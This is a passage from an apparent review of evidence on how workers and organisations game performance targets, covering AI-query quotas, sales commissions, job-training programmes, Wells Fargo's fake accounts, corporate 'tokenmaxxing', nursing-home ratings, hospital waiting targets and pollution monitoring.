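After three months of complaints that 200 queries took too much time, headquarters halved the target to 100. It announced the change in a memo rather than a formal notice, and some branches treated it as a suggestion. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched to the new target in July, 8 switched between August and December, and 15 were still enforcing the old one at the end of the year.

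Branches switched from a 200-query target to a 100-query target at different times, which created a natural experiment. Gong and colleagues analysed it with difference-in-differences, using the branches still on the 200-query target as the comparison group. In each branch, employees' query counts bunched near 200 until the branch switched and then at 100, which showed that employees did face different targets.

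The lower target reduced use by 28.7 queries per employee per month, or 30 percent of the average. Repeated or off-task queries accounted for 26 of the 28.7, about 90 percent.

Because the branches switched at different times, a standard analysis partly compares those that switched late with those that had already switched. This can distort the estimate if the effect grows or fades over time. Gong and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a method that avoids such comparisons, and tried several other variations.

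| Version of the analysis | All queries | Repeated or off-task | Other work-related | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | −28.7 | −26.0 | −2.7 | +7% |
| Early switchers never used as the comparison | −31.4 | −26.7 | −4.7 | +8% |
| Month of the switch left out | −25.3 | −24.4 | −0.9 | +7% |
| Only employees who stayed all year | −28.3 | −25.8 | −2.5 | +9% |
| Each branch allowed its own trend | −32.0 | −23.3 | −8.7 | +8% |

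The falls in total use and in poor queries barely change, but the loss of useful queries is less certain. When the analysis allows each branch its own trend, that loss grows to almost 9 a month and becomes marginally significant, and poor queries account for 73 percent of the total fall instead of 90. Even in the main analysis, the margin of error runs from a loss of 14 work-related queries to a gain of 7.

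The average also combines two different responses. Employees who had come close to 200 in at least one month cut their use by about 59 queries, about 20 of which were work-related and not repeated. Everyone else sent 13 fewer poor queries and 14 more good ones. Lowering the target may therefore have reduced real use among the people who had been complying, unless those 20 queries were also sent only to reach the target. This split is less secure than the overall result because Gong and colleagues sorted employees by their earlier use, and heavy users tend to use less over time and light users more, whatever the target is.

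Queries that named a specific task, product and customer or problem rose by 11.5 per employee per month, from an average of fewer than 15 before the change. Gong and colleagues see this as a move toward more valuable use. Another possibility is that employees had been splitting detailed questions into several vague ones to reach 200 queries, and stopped when they needed only 100. In that case, the assistant's real contribution may have changed less than the number of specific queries did.

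More people tried the assistant for the first time around the month when their branch switched from a target of 200 queries to one of 100, perhaps because the lower target looked more achievable.

### Seven percent more sales

Gong and colleagues also had monthly sales figures for more than 500 sales employees. Sales did not count toward the query quota, so they serve as a kind of audit measure. They rose by 7 percent after a branch lowered the target. Before the change, sales had followed similar paths in branches that lowered the target and those that did not.

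The salespeople worked in only eight branches, so the researchers dropped each branch in turn to check whether a single unusual one had produced the result. The estimate stayed about the same. A test designed for small numbers of branches gave a range of 1 to 14 percent. The researchers also shuffled the switching dates among branches 1,000 times, and the real estimate was far out in the tail of the estimates from the shuffled dates.

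Still, the saved time can't easily explain a 7 percent gain in sales. Salespeople sent about 30 fewer queries a month, which frees only an hour even at two minutes each. Gong and colleagues also report month-to-month correlations between sales and each kind of query. Based on those, the drop in poor queries would correspond to only about 0.7 percent more sales, a tenth of the estimated gain.

The true effect may be near the bottom of the range, or the timing of the queries may have mattered more than their number. A salesperson who is 120 queries short on the 27th has to type them in on the same days when she might be closing deals. Gong and colleagues mention this crowding-out as one possible mechanism, but their data can't separate it from the others.

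The branches also weren't randomly assigned to switch. Before July, those that eventually switched averaged 88 queries per employee per month, compared with 67 in those that never did. This difference is not statistically significant, but with 42 branches, a test could easily miss a real difference. A branch that acts promptly on a vague memo may be better run in other ways too. The similar trends before the switch make this less of a concern, but a branch's managers could still have made some other improvement in the month it switched.

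The study therefore measured the harm from the higher quota only for sales staff, and that harm includes the whole burden of complying as well as the gaming. It did not compare 200 queries a month with no target. Nobody knows how the mandate affected sales when it began, because every branch had it. The early gain in first-time users might have been smaller if the firm had started at 100 queries a month.

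### The end of the financial year

The effect of deadlines is harder to isolate than that of quotas because the calendar also affects business in other ways. A toy maker sells more in December whether or not its sales staff have a bonus to earn. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, separated the two effects by comparing companies whose financial years end in different months. If two similar manufacturers both have a busy December, but only the one whose financial year ends in June also has a busy June, the season can't explain the June peak.

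Oyer found that manufacturers' sales were higher at the end of the financial year, and lower at the beginning, than in the middle. Prices also varied over the financial year. These patterns fit how companies usually pay salespeople and executives, with rewards that jump or accelerate once the year's revenue passes some level.

Staff may have produced the sales pattern by working harder as the deadline approached and relaxing afterwards, by persuading customers to order in June what they would have ordered in July, or by recording July's orders early. In their chapter for Heckman and colleagues, Courty and Marschke note that the pattern is an accounting trick if salespeople only changed their reports, but a misallocation of work if they moved their effort around the year. Oyer's results establish that companies' sales follow their financial years, but they do not measure how much the companies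 lost.

### Discounts that pay for a better commission

Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, estimated that cost for one leading vendor of business software. The vendor's salespeople earned a higher commission rate the more they had already sold that quarter.

Suppose the commission rate is 5 percent on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 15 percent on anything above that. A salesperson who has already sold $1 million is negotiating a $400,000 deal, which the customer would willingly sign next quarter. If she waits, the deal will fall in the 5 percent band and earn her $20,000. If she offers another 10 percent off to get a signature this week, she earns 15 percent of $360,000, or $54,000. The company pays her the extra $34,000 in commission on top of the $40,000 it gave up in price.

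*The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014) describes Larkin's records of close to 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years. For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later, then estimated the additional discount associated with that incentive. IZA World of Labor reports a large spike in deals on the last day of the quarter and smaller spikes early in the quarter and in its last few weeks. A salesperson having a bad quarter had reason to hold a deal back to start the next quarter well. Discounts averaged above 35 percent at the start and end of the quarter and below 30 percent in the middle.

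Larkin estimated that this mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8 percent of its revenue. He also checked whether the vendor was deliberately offering lower prices to customers who were willing to pay less, and ruled that out as the explanation.

A reader of Kwak's article who had spent 25 years in the industry offered a different account. In his experience, salespeople could rarely give discounts above 30 percent without approval, and the pressure to close deals came from executives chasing quarterly results. Customers had also learned to wait for the end of the quarter. These factors would explain a general surge well, but they explain less well why discounts varied with what an individual salesperson stood to gain from the timing, which is what Larkin measured.

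Managers may share the blame, since many of them have quotas of their own. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior*, used pay records from 244 firms to study sales managers who were close to their own target. Such a manager has a personal reason to keep a weak salesperson or lower that person's quota. Benson estimates that this motive explains 13 to 15 percent of the quota adjustments and retentions among poor performers. The estimate doesn't measure how much money these decisions cost the firms.

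Larkin's 6 to 8 percent is the cost of the pricing alone. Kwak points out that the commission plan may also make people work harder, possibly enough to pay for the discounts. The plan may appeal especially to overconfident salespeople, who work for high rates they will probably never reach. Larkin did not observe the same vendor with a flat commission, so we can't tell from his figure whether the plan was a mistake.

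The employer also loses money rather than neglected work. The salesperson buys a better score, as the airlines did by padding their schedules, and she does it with her employer's money. A phone call offering another 10 percent off takes little time. Most of the money the employer loses goes to customers as discounts.

### Trainees waiting to be counted

Job-training centres under the Job Training Partnership Act provide better evidence that gaming a deadline can damage the work itself. For most of the programme's first decade, a centre's extra funding depended mainly on the share of its trainees who had a job on the day it formally closed their cases, and the centre could partly choose that day.

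Under the previous programme, centres had kept some people on their books for two or three years after last seeing them, apparently to avoid reporting them as failures. The Department of Labor then required centres to close a case after 90 days without services. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) reports that if a trainee had a job when her training finished, centres typically closed her case at once, before she could lose the job. If she didn't have one, they kept the case open until she found work or the 90th day arrived.

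Waiting to record trainees' employment status raised the centres' reported employment rate from 47.0 to 58.3 percent but made no difference to the trainees' lives. Trainees moved in and out of work, and the centres had found a way to record their status at a favourable time.

The habit also left each centre with a stock of unemployed former trainees at the end of the programme year. Suppose a centre wins its award if at least 60 percent of the cases it closes are people with jobs. It has closed 100 cases, 65 of them with jobs, and has 20 unemployed people waiting. Closing all 20 would lower its rate to 54 percent, but it can close 8 and still win, carrying the other 12 into the next year. If 80 of the 100 had jobs, it could close all 20 and still win. If only 50 did, it has already lost this year's award and may as well close all 20 now, so that they don't count against it next year.

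The centres behaved much like this, closing the cases of unemployed trainees sooner at the end of the year when the centres were far above or far below their target. A centre that delayed closing cases only for the trainees' benefit would have had no reason to consider how far it was from its target.

*An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) tested whether this behaviour was only bookkeeping, and concluded that it harmed the programme's real goal of raising what trainees could earn. The paper drew on a national study in which 16 centres offered training to a randomly chosen group of accepted applicants and turned the others away for 18 months.

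Trainees' earnings rose less at the centres that did more of this timing. The centres were also more likely to cut training short in June, at the end of the programme year, and people in training that month gained less from it. Courty and Marschke conclude that monitoring cases and choosing dates took staff time away from training. In the terms of the multitask model, the gaming diverted effort from the unmeasured good.

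The comparison between centres is the weaker part of this evidence, because there were at most 16 centres and a badly run one might both train people poorly and worry more about its figures. Bad management is harder to use as an explanation for the June results, which concern when the training took place. But people who enrol at a time of year that puts them in training in June may differ from other trainees. Random assignment doesn't rule this out, because it decided only who got training.

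In 1990 the Department of Labor began to replace the old measure with employment and earnings over the three months after a case closed. Courty and Marschke later surveyed staff at 13 of the 16 centres. Nine of the eleven administrators who answered this part said caseworkers had started to keep track of people until the three months ended. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothing during that time, and caseworkers pressed employers to keep a client on until the third month. Every administrator said the centre had no contact with clients after that. Some of this help may have done lasting good, but Courty and Marschke suspect that the reform partly just shifted the centres' attention to a date three months later.

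Gaming of this sort doesn't always do noticeable harm. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied job-placement providers whose contracts gradually moved from partial to full payment by results. They found that providers selected clients who were easier to place and gamed the system in other ways, but that this had little impact on the programme's outcomes. Full payment by results seemed to increase job placement among readily employable clients, but not how long their jobs lasted.

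## Case reports and anecdotes

Many people first learn about misdirected effort from a story, such as the one about a Soviet factory that makes a single enormous nail to meet a quota set in tonnes, or the one about people in colonial India who breed cobras to collect a bounty. The evidence for the best-known stories ranges from almost none to thousands of pages of records.

### One giant nail

In the usual version of the Soviet nail factory story, planners in Moscow set a factory's quota as a number of nails, and the factory makes masses of tiny, useless ones. When the planners switch the quota to weight, the factory makes a few huge ones. Neither quota measures whether the nails come in a mix of sizes that builders can use.

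Contributors to a thread on Skeptics Stack Exchange, a site where people look for evidence behind popular claims, found two sources from the 1950s. The older is a cartoon, apparently from 1954, in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*. In it, a worker asks who needs such a gigantic nail, and an official replies that it doesn't matter because they have fulfilled the plan.

In 1957 *Newsweek* reported a milder version as fact. In it, a factory in Kuibyshev, on the Volga, made only small nails to meet a quota based on number. When builders ran short of large nails, the authorities changed the quota to weight, and the manager switched entirely to large ones, never making any medium nails. The story may be true, since it names a city and the nails would have been usable. But nobody in the thread found factory records, and the magazine could have repeated an existing joke.

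The giant nail is a joke about a real problem, and there is better evidence for similar behaviour with other Soviet goods. One contributor cites a book on Soviet planning that describes a chemical equipment factory whose output was measured by weight, and which avoided switching to better models because they were lighter. Another contributor cites a shoe factory that made 100,000 pairs of boys' shoes instead of more useful men's sizes, because it could get more pairs out of the same leather and earn a bonus.

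### The cobra bounty

In the cobra story, usually set in Delhi, the British offer a reward for dead cobras and people start breeding them. The government then cancels the reward, and the breeders release their snakes, leaving more cobras than before. The economist Horst Siebert named this the "cobra effect" in 2001.

Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces the story to Madras, in southern India. In 1872 the government there began paying two annas for each venomous snake. People handed in 74 snakes that March and 425,057 the following March. After spending nearly £16,000 in a year, the government halved the reward and limited it to cobras. A September 1873 newspaper report of the cut mentioned an allegation that some people had bred cobras for the money. The same sentence cast doubt on the allegation, since there seemed to be an endless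 supply of wild snakes on the uncultivated land. The passage doesn't mention anyone releasing snakes.

The government of Bombay repeated the idea in 1877, when it argued against higher rewards, saying they would encourage people to breed snakes, but it cited no case of this. Ten years later it asked the Bombay Natural History Society about breeding. The society's secretary called it "highly improbable" and knew of no cobra that had ever bred in captivity. He thought the rumour arose because people who found snake eggs kept them until they hatched, to claim the reward for any venomous young. Most of those eggs would presumably have hatched anyway.

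Friends of Snakes Society also quotes Sir Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical official, who wrote in 1891 that venomous snakes grow too slowly for breeding to pay. The society finds his opinion especially useful because he supported bounties, but that support also gave him a strong reason to dismiss an objection to them, so the naturalists' reply is better evidence. As a conservation group, the society has its own reasons for wanting to discredit the story. Still, it searched newspapers and government files and found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. Somebody may have raised a few snakes, but the Delhi story is almost certainly false.

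### Rat tails in Hanoi

In 1902, the French authorities in Hanoi feared an outbreak of plague and offered one cent for every dead rat. Officials didn't want thousands of corpses at city hall, so they asked only for the tails. About three months later, they noticed live rats without tails. They then discovered rat farms in villages outside the city and a trade that brought in rats from all over northern Vietnam.

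In a French archive, the historian Michael Vann found about a hundred forms listing the rats killed each day from April to July 1902. In *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, an interview with Franceschini, he recounts that the totals rose from a few hundred a day to between 7,000 and 14,000, and eventually fell to zero. The file contained no explanation for the numbers. *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018) describes how Vann spent about six years filling in the rest from other archives, memoirs and medical records.

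Accounts of the order of events differ. In both interviews, the high totals seem to result from the bounty. But according to Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, squads of hired rat-catchers reached the peak of 20,114 rats on 12 June, before the city opened the bounty to everyone. If that is correct, the record total is not evidence of rat farming.

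The forms also can't show that the bounty left Hanoi with more rats, though people often conclude that it did. Releasing a rat after cutting off its tail doesn't change the city's rat population, and farmed rats add to it only if they escape. The reports of farming are more believable than the rumour from Madras, because the officials who made them had found tailless rats and were admitting that people had fooled them.

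### Sales goals at Wells Fargo

The false accounts at the American bank Wells Fargo are far better documented. After regulators fined the bank in September 2016, its independent directors hired a law firm, which conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) sets out the results.

The retail bank wanted to sell more accounts, cards and other products every year. Its leaders often knew the sales targets were out of reach. People called them "50/50 plans" because the leaders expected only half of the regions to meet them. Frequent reports ranked the districts. In early 2012, a banker who made about 9 qualifying sales a day could earn an extra $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Bankers who fell short risked a poor review and sometimes lost their jobs.

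Some employees opened accounts without asking the customer. Others opened accounts that nobody needed, often for relatives. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts. Most of this was gaming, but the bank's annual January sales campaign also shifted effort away from other work. Daily targets went up for the month, and some areas cancelled all training. Bankers also held back accounts in December so that they would count in January.

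The bank did have something like an audit measure. It tracked the share of new accounts in which customers deposited more than a trivial sum, since a customer who never uses an account probably didn't want it. This share fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012.

Over time, the bank attached rewards to this measure too. From 2010, district managers could lose part of their bonus if the share was too low, and some bankers needed a $100 deposit in a new account to get credit for the sale. Some moved money from a customer's existing account into the new one, or deposited their own money and then withdrew it. The head of the Arizona region told a manager to aim for the minimum of 87.5 percent, because insisting on more would reduce sales. Staff also tampered with customer surveys. One branch manager had her employees falsify phone numbers so that the bank couldn't reach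 customers who might give a poor score, and at least 192 numbers disappeared.

The directors' consultants counted allegations of sales misconduct and the departures that followed from them.

| Quarter | Allegations | Dismissals and resignations |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2007 | 288 | 61 |
| October–December 2013 | 1,469 | 447 |
| January–March 2016 | 958 | 162 |

Misconduct seems to have grown as the goals became harder to meet and fallen after 2013, when the goals began to rise more slowly. But the peak came in the quarter when a newspaper exposed the problem, which may have prompted more people to report it. The bank also began policing sales more closely, so the later fall isn't clear evidence that the goals drove misconduct.

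The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, fined the bank $100 million. CFPB (2016) lists further penalties of $35 million to another federal regulator and $50 million to Los Angeles. The bank's own analysis found that employees had opened more than two million deposit and credit card accounts that customers may not have authorised. The CFPB's consent order counts 1,534,280 such deposit accounts, about 85,000 of which had incurred a total of about $2 million in fees. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 people for sales violations in a little over five years. It dropped its product sales goals that September, and the directors later cut or took back more than $180 million of senior managers' pay.

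Senior managers had seen many of the warning signs. According to a 2004 internal memo, cases of sales gaming had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680, and regional leaders later complained repeatedly about the goals. In November 2013, the chief executive asked how many employees the bank was dismissing for sales violations. He and other leaders took the answer, about 1 percent of the retail bank's staff, as good news because it seemed to mean that 99 percent were behaving well. But the figure included only people who had been caught. If the bank was catching one offender in five, 5 percent of its staff were breaking the rules.

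CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million* blames both sales targets and pay incentives, but the directors concluded that pressure from managers mattered more than bonuses, because employees who confessed usually mentioned the pressure and seldom the money. The directors concede that these explanations may be partly self-serving, since acting out of fear is easier to excuse than acting out of greed. If the directors are right, however, abolishing the bonuses but keeping the rankings would have solved little.

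The directors were also investigating a failure that happened under their own supervision. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that they had failed even to identify its root causes. The directors' account of what happened in the branches is probably more reliable than their division of the blame.

### Padding the use of AI

In early 2026, reports began to appear that employees were inflating their use of artificial intelligence. Many firms were tracking how many tokens (the units of text that an AI model processes) each person used. Munis (2026) describes a leaderboard at Meta that an employee had built independently. It covered more than 85,000 staff, listed the top 250 users and gave out titles such as "Token Legend".

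The news site The Information broke the story of Meta's internal leaderboard for AI token use on 6 April. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, confirmed a day later that Meta had taken the leaderboard down. Engineers at Meta told him that people near the top were producing throwaway work, and that many developers ran AI agents that used huge numbers of tokens and achieved little. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* reports that some staff left agents running for hours to inflate their token counts.

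Meta staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. Gergely calculates that this would cost $900 million at one AI company's public prices, though Meta presumably paid much less. The total includes useful work, so it doesn't measure how much of the use was padding.

The Decoder adds that the top user "averaged" 281 billion tokens, but does not make the period clear. A daily average that high would be 14 percent of the whole company's use. The figure is more likely the total for the full 30 days, which would still be about 400 times the average employee's use.

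One Meta engineer suspected that the company had wanted the extra use all along, because records of staff working with AI could help train its next model. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that an employee built the leaderboard independently, though the company may have been happy to let it run.

The most convincing testimony comes from a Microsoft engineer who admitted to Gergely that they padded their AI use. They asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, which took about ten times longer than reading it, and had the AI build prototypes only to throw them away. The engineer was fairly new and worried about seeming to use too little AI, but didn't care about topping a ranking. At Salesforce, which showed staff the minimum they were expected to spend on AI, developers looked up what their colleagues had spent and aimed slightly higher. If everyone does that, average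 spending keeps rising even though nobody needs more AI.

The padding cost money and took up some working time, but there is less evidence that other work suffered. One developer at Meta blamed some outages on carelessly generated code, but this was a second-hand impression that nobody seems to have checked. Nobody outside these companies has separated the useful requests from the padding, whereas researchers did so at the Chinese medical-device firm with a quota of AI queries.

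In May the Financial Times reported similar behaviour at Amazon. According to Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026), by mid-June Amazon had scrapped its usage leaderboard, and Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping their employees' use of AI. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026) attributes the wider retreat to costs rising without a similar rise in productivity. Padded usage would produce that pattern, but so would a lot of sincere use that didn't help much.

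### How a story gets told

A single well-documented case can prove that people sometimes behave in a certain way. At Wells Fargo, for example, bank staff forged accounts to meet sales goals. A case can also reveal a method that an outsider might not have guessed, such as moving a customer's money to make an unwanted account look used, so that inspectors at other banks know to look for it. It can also show how managers overlooked the problem.

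A case can't show how common the behaviour is, and collecting more cases of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose 1,000 companies set a target, and it seriously harms 20 of them. Journalists report on 15 of those 20 and on one of the other 980. Someone who judged by those 16 stories would conclude that such targets do serious harm 94 percent of the time, when the true figure is 2 percent.

Shopify, an e-commerce company, is a rare reported case of a harmless target. It built a token leaderboard in 2025, and Gergely reports that the leaderboard worked well. The head of engineering asked the heaviest users what they were doing, which would have made padding embarrassing, and the company later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. The evidence comes mainly from the executive who ran it, and Gergely probably included the case only as a contrast with the failures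 elsewhere.

The Hanoi story went through several rounds of selection. Vann was bored with tax and road-building documents and began requesting files with odd titles. He opened this one because of its label, "Destruction of Animals in the City". He published an article in 2003, expecting a few dozen colleagues to read it. In 2012 the producers of Freakonomics, a popular economics programme, invited him to talk about perverse incentives, a concept he had never heard of, and economists began to cite him. If the bounty had simply reduced the number of rats, the file would probably have remained unknown. Kerr likewise chose examples that fit the theme of his essay, rewarding one thing while hoping for another.

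Even a full record of one case can't show what would have happened without the measure. Some Wells Fargo bankers might have cheated under gentler goals, and some Meta engineers would have run wasteful agents out of curiosity. By the time Wells Fargo dropped its goals, it had also tightened its checks and faced public disgrace, so its later conduct doesn't show the effect of dropping the goals alone. To find out how often sales goals lead to false accounts, researchers would have to list the banks with such goals before knowing which had false accounts, then examine accounts at all of them and at similar banks without goals.

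## When the one being measured is an organisation

When a government sets a hospital a target, the hospital's response depends on the effort of hundreds of people, most of whom earn the same whether or not the hospital meets the target. Findings about workers on a bonus therefore apply to a hospital, a firm or a local government only if something links the target to the people who do the work.

Pressure to meet an organisation's target usually reaches its staff through a chain of principals and agents. For example, a minister threatens to dismiss a hospital's chief executive, who presses the department heads, who change the staff rota. The pressure can fade on the way down if surgeons ignore the emails about waiting lists, but it can also grow, as it did with the sales goals at Wells Fargo.

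Organisations can also respond in ways a single worker can't, such as moving money between departments, hiring temporary staff for a week or changing which clients they take. The six conditions under which the multitask model predicts substantial effort substitution still apply, but whether they hold now depends on budgets, managers and outsiders.

| Condition in the multitask model | What it means for an organisation |
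|---|---|
| 1. The efforts compete | Money, staff or beds are limited, so more of one service means less of another |
| 2. The principal can't see the neglected good | Regulators and customers can't see the loss, or can't compare it between organisations |
| 3. The incentive is strong | Missing the target costs jobs, customers or funding, and the staff who do the work feel the pressure |
| 4. Unpaid motivation doesn't fill the gap | Professional standards don't stop staff from neglecting unmeasured work |
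| 5. There is slack to reallocate | Managers are free to move people and money |
| 6. No later reward protects the neglected good | The organisation's reputation doesn't suffer later |

### Nursing homes with published scores

Rothstein reported that American nursing homes improved on the standards that Medicare published from 2002 but did worse in inspections overall. He left open whether inspectors had become stricter. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found the same pattern but no evidence that homes had cut spending on quality, which suggests that they shifted effort rather than reducing it.

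A companion paper, Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, helps address the concern about stricter inspectors. Medicare published the results in six pilot states in April 2002 and everywhere else in November. Lu compared 5,434 homes that inspectors visited between January and September of that year, leaving out states that already had report cards. After April, homes in the pilot states received about 1.2 more citations per inspection than the trend in the other states would predict. A nationwide crackdown would have affected both groups.

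Citations rose for residents' quality of life and for administration, but hardly changed for unpublished aspects of care itself. If inspectors in the pilot states alone had become stricter, citations should have risen for everything they checked. Lu suggests that some of the unpublished aspects of care have a lot in common with the published standards, so work on one helps the other, while the rest compete with those standards for nurses' time. In the model's terms, condition 1 held for only part of the job.

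Condition 3 seems to have held too. Phone inquiries about nursing homes more than doubled, and visits to Medicare's web pages on their quality rose tenfold. The inspection results were already public, but families found them hard to compare, so condition 2 held only loosely.

Among the published measures, the share of residents with bowel and bladder problems fell by about 1 percentage point, from an average of 4.6 percent, but only two of the five that Lu examined improved significantly. There were only six pilot states, so other events in one or two of them could also have affected the results. Lu, like Rothstein, doesn't take the extra citations as proof that care got worse overall, because the published standards may have mattered most to residents.

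*Does information matter* studied the same policy with data from 1999 to 2005 and found that publishing scores was generally unrelated to the quality of homes or the demand for them. Lu (2012) had found that demand became sensitive to the published scores. The longer period in *Does information matter* may explain some of the disagreement, because a quick response to publicity could have faded.

In 2008 the inspection record, which Lu had used as an audit measure, became part of what nursing homes were measured on. The US government introduced a five-star rating that year, and Lu (2023) told a Senate committee that it relied heavily on inspectors' citations. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, examined how homes behave when inspectors come. On the day of the strongest response, a home's nurses worked 10.2 more hours in total than usual and its nursing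 assistants 6.6 more. Admissions were 9 percent lower. Temporary discharges were 4 percent higher, mostly because homes sent residents to hospital and took them back later. The day after the inspection ended, staffing returned to normal or slightly below.

Inspections are supposed to be unannounced, though there are anecdotes of homes finding out the date in advance. Chen and Dillender couldn't check this properly because the records of when inspections began are unreliable.

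This gaming inflated the ratings, but they were still informative. Because sicker patients may choose different homes, Chen and Dillender compared patients by how much closer they lived to a highly rated home than to a poorly rated one. They estimate that staying in a highly rated home reduced the risk of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, about 5 percent of the average risk. The difference was larger among homes that changed their staffing less for the inspectors. But ratings explained only about a tenth of the variation in homes' effects on mortality. Some citations led homes to fix the cited problem, and there was little evidence that they affected the quality of the homes' other work.

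### Two readings of the English waiting-time targets

In 2000 the English government promised that by March 2001 no patient would wait more than 18 months for planned hospital treatment. It then lowered the limit in steps to 6 months by December 2005. The government published each hospital's results. Managers of poorly performing hospitals could lose their jobs, while successful hospitals gained more freedom and could keep some of their surpluses.

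Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood called this regime "targets and terror" and compared it with the targets that Soviet planners set for factory managers. In a 2006 article, they argued that it relied on two doubtful assumptions: that the measured part of a health service can stand for the whole, and that gaming doesn't matter. If either is wrong, a falling waiting list is weak evidence that the health service has improved.

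In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) tested for the harm that critics feared by comparing changes in England and Scotland. Scotland had run its health service under the same policy as England until 1999 but did not adopt the new regime. For several years it kept a 12-month limit, published no hospital results and made no comparable threat to managers. The researchers then checked whether English hospitals under more pressure showed the same pattern.

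They found that the targets cut waits by 13 days on average, with much larger reductions among the longest waits. The policy was aimed at a minority of patients, and if only one in twenty of all patients had benefited, a 13-day average would mean that each of them waited about 260 days less. Hospitals also treated more planned patients. The researchers found no drop in emergency admissions or in the length of patients' stays, and no sign that hospitals treated patients in the wrong order to meet the targets. They also found no decline in the quality of care, which improved by some measures.

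Propper and colleagues did find some gaming. The target covered only patients on an "active" list, and hospitals could suspend patients who were unfit for surgery or couldn't attend. Time spent suspended didn't count, so a patient who waited ten months, two of them suspended, would count as waiting eight and meet a nine-month limit. English hospitals suspended and removed more patients under the targets. The researchers concluded from their quality measures that this hadn't harmed patients' health.

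Some of these null results are stronger than others. Hospitals have little control over how many emergency patients arrive, as the researchers point out, so a steady number of admissions is weak evidence that those patients got no less attention. Length of stay is a better test, since discharging people early is an obvious way to free beds. The comparison with Scotland also can't separate the effect of the targets from that of England's other reforms, although the evidence from individual English hospitals helps.

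Critics of the targets often mention an eye hospital in Bristol. They say it met its targets for new patients by failing to arrange follow-up appointments for existing ones, some of whom lost part or all of their sight. Such effort substitution could have happened without affecting the comparison with Scotland, because national averages can hide serious harm at one clinic, and neither emergency admissions nor length of stay would reveal missed outpatient appointments. But one clinic isn't enough evidence that the targets did more harm than good.

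Bevan and Hood were right that hospitals gamed the waiting lists, but gaming probably didn't produce most of the improvement. Propper and colleagues studied how long treated patients had waited and how many patients hospitals treated, and a hospital couldn't have improved both just by deleting names from a list.

Propper and colleagues suggest that such a strong incentive did so little visible damage perhaps because nearly everyone agreed that the measured problem was serious, which led staff to treat the target as a mission. Hospitals may also have had spare capacity. If operating theatres stood idle for part of the week, hospitals could treat more planned patients without taking anything from other patients, and condition 1 would not hold.

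A separate target required emergency departments to deal with patients within four hours. Club Troppo's *When big brother knows best* (2018) quotes the abstract of a study that used the bunching of waiting times to estimate the target's effects. The target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes. It also distorted medical decisions, since doctors treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them for expensive inpatient care. Yet deaths fell by 14 percent. Differences in the effect by how ill patients were and how crowded the hospital was suggested that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, had saved lives. Waiting is dangerous in an emergency, so a measure of speed was well aligned with the goal. The target still cost money, and the abstract doesn't establish whether other patients lost out because of the extra admissions.

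### Air monitors that run one day in six

The US Clean Air Act sets limits on fine dust and soot in the air. Counties that exceed these limits face stricter rules for their factories and can lose federal money for roads. But at many sites the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allows monitoring only every sixth day, on dates it publishes before the year begins. The agency estimates that this costs about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring.

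In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days around sites that were monitored one day in six. Particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. There was no gap around sites with daily monitoring, and the gap disappeared when a site's monitor closed. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so it is hard to explain the gap except as a response to the monitoring schedule.

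A gap of 1.6 percent can matter to a county near the limit. One of the limits was an average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. If the satellite gap also held at ground level, a county averaging 15.2 on unmonitored days would record about 14.96 and pass. The ground-level gap could differ, because the satellite passes over at about 10:30 in the morning and measures the whole column of air. Zou found that the satellite gap exceeded 7 percent when a county's recent pollution had been close to the limit, and was almost zero when its air had been clean.

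Evidence from after the monitors closed suggested that pollution had been unusually low on monitored days and no higher than usual on the others. People therefore seem to have cut pollution for a day without making up for it later, which is gaming rather than effort substitution. The EPA still received a misleading average, and may have spared some counties from rules that would have cleaned their air all year.

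It is unclear who coordinated this, because the penalty falls on a county while the pollution comes from many factories, vehicles and households. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, Zou found that local governments were 10 percent more likely to issue a public air-quality warning on monitored days. These warnings ask people to pollute less, so they are one way a county can influence the polluters it depends on to meet its target. The pollution gap between monitored and unmonitored days also tended to be large where there were many wood product manufacturers, a dirty industry whose plants often run below capacity. That fits condition 5, since a plant with spare capacity can more easily choose when to run.

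A daily monitor doesn't help much if a local government can switch it off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for suspicious gaps. One in Jersey City took 33 percent fewer samples on days with pollution alerts, and 14 metropolitan areas had clusters of monitors with similar patterns. In China, by contrast, *Informed Enforcement* found that real-time monitors led officials to enforce the rules more strictly against local firms, and that total pollution fell. Continuous monitoring leaves polluters no unmonitored days to exploit, though it covers only the pollutants that the monitors detect.

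### When competition removes those who ignore the measure

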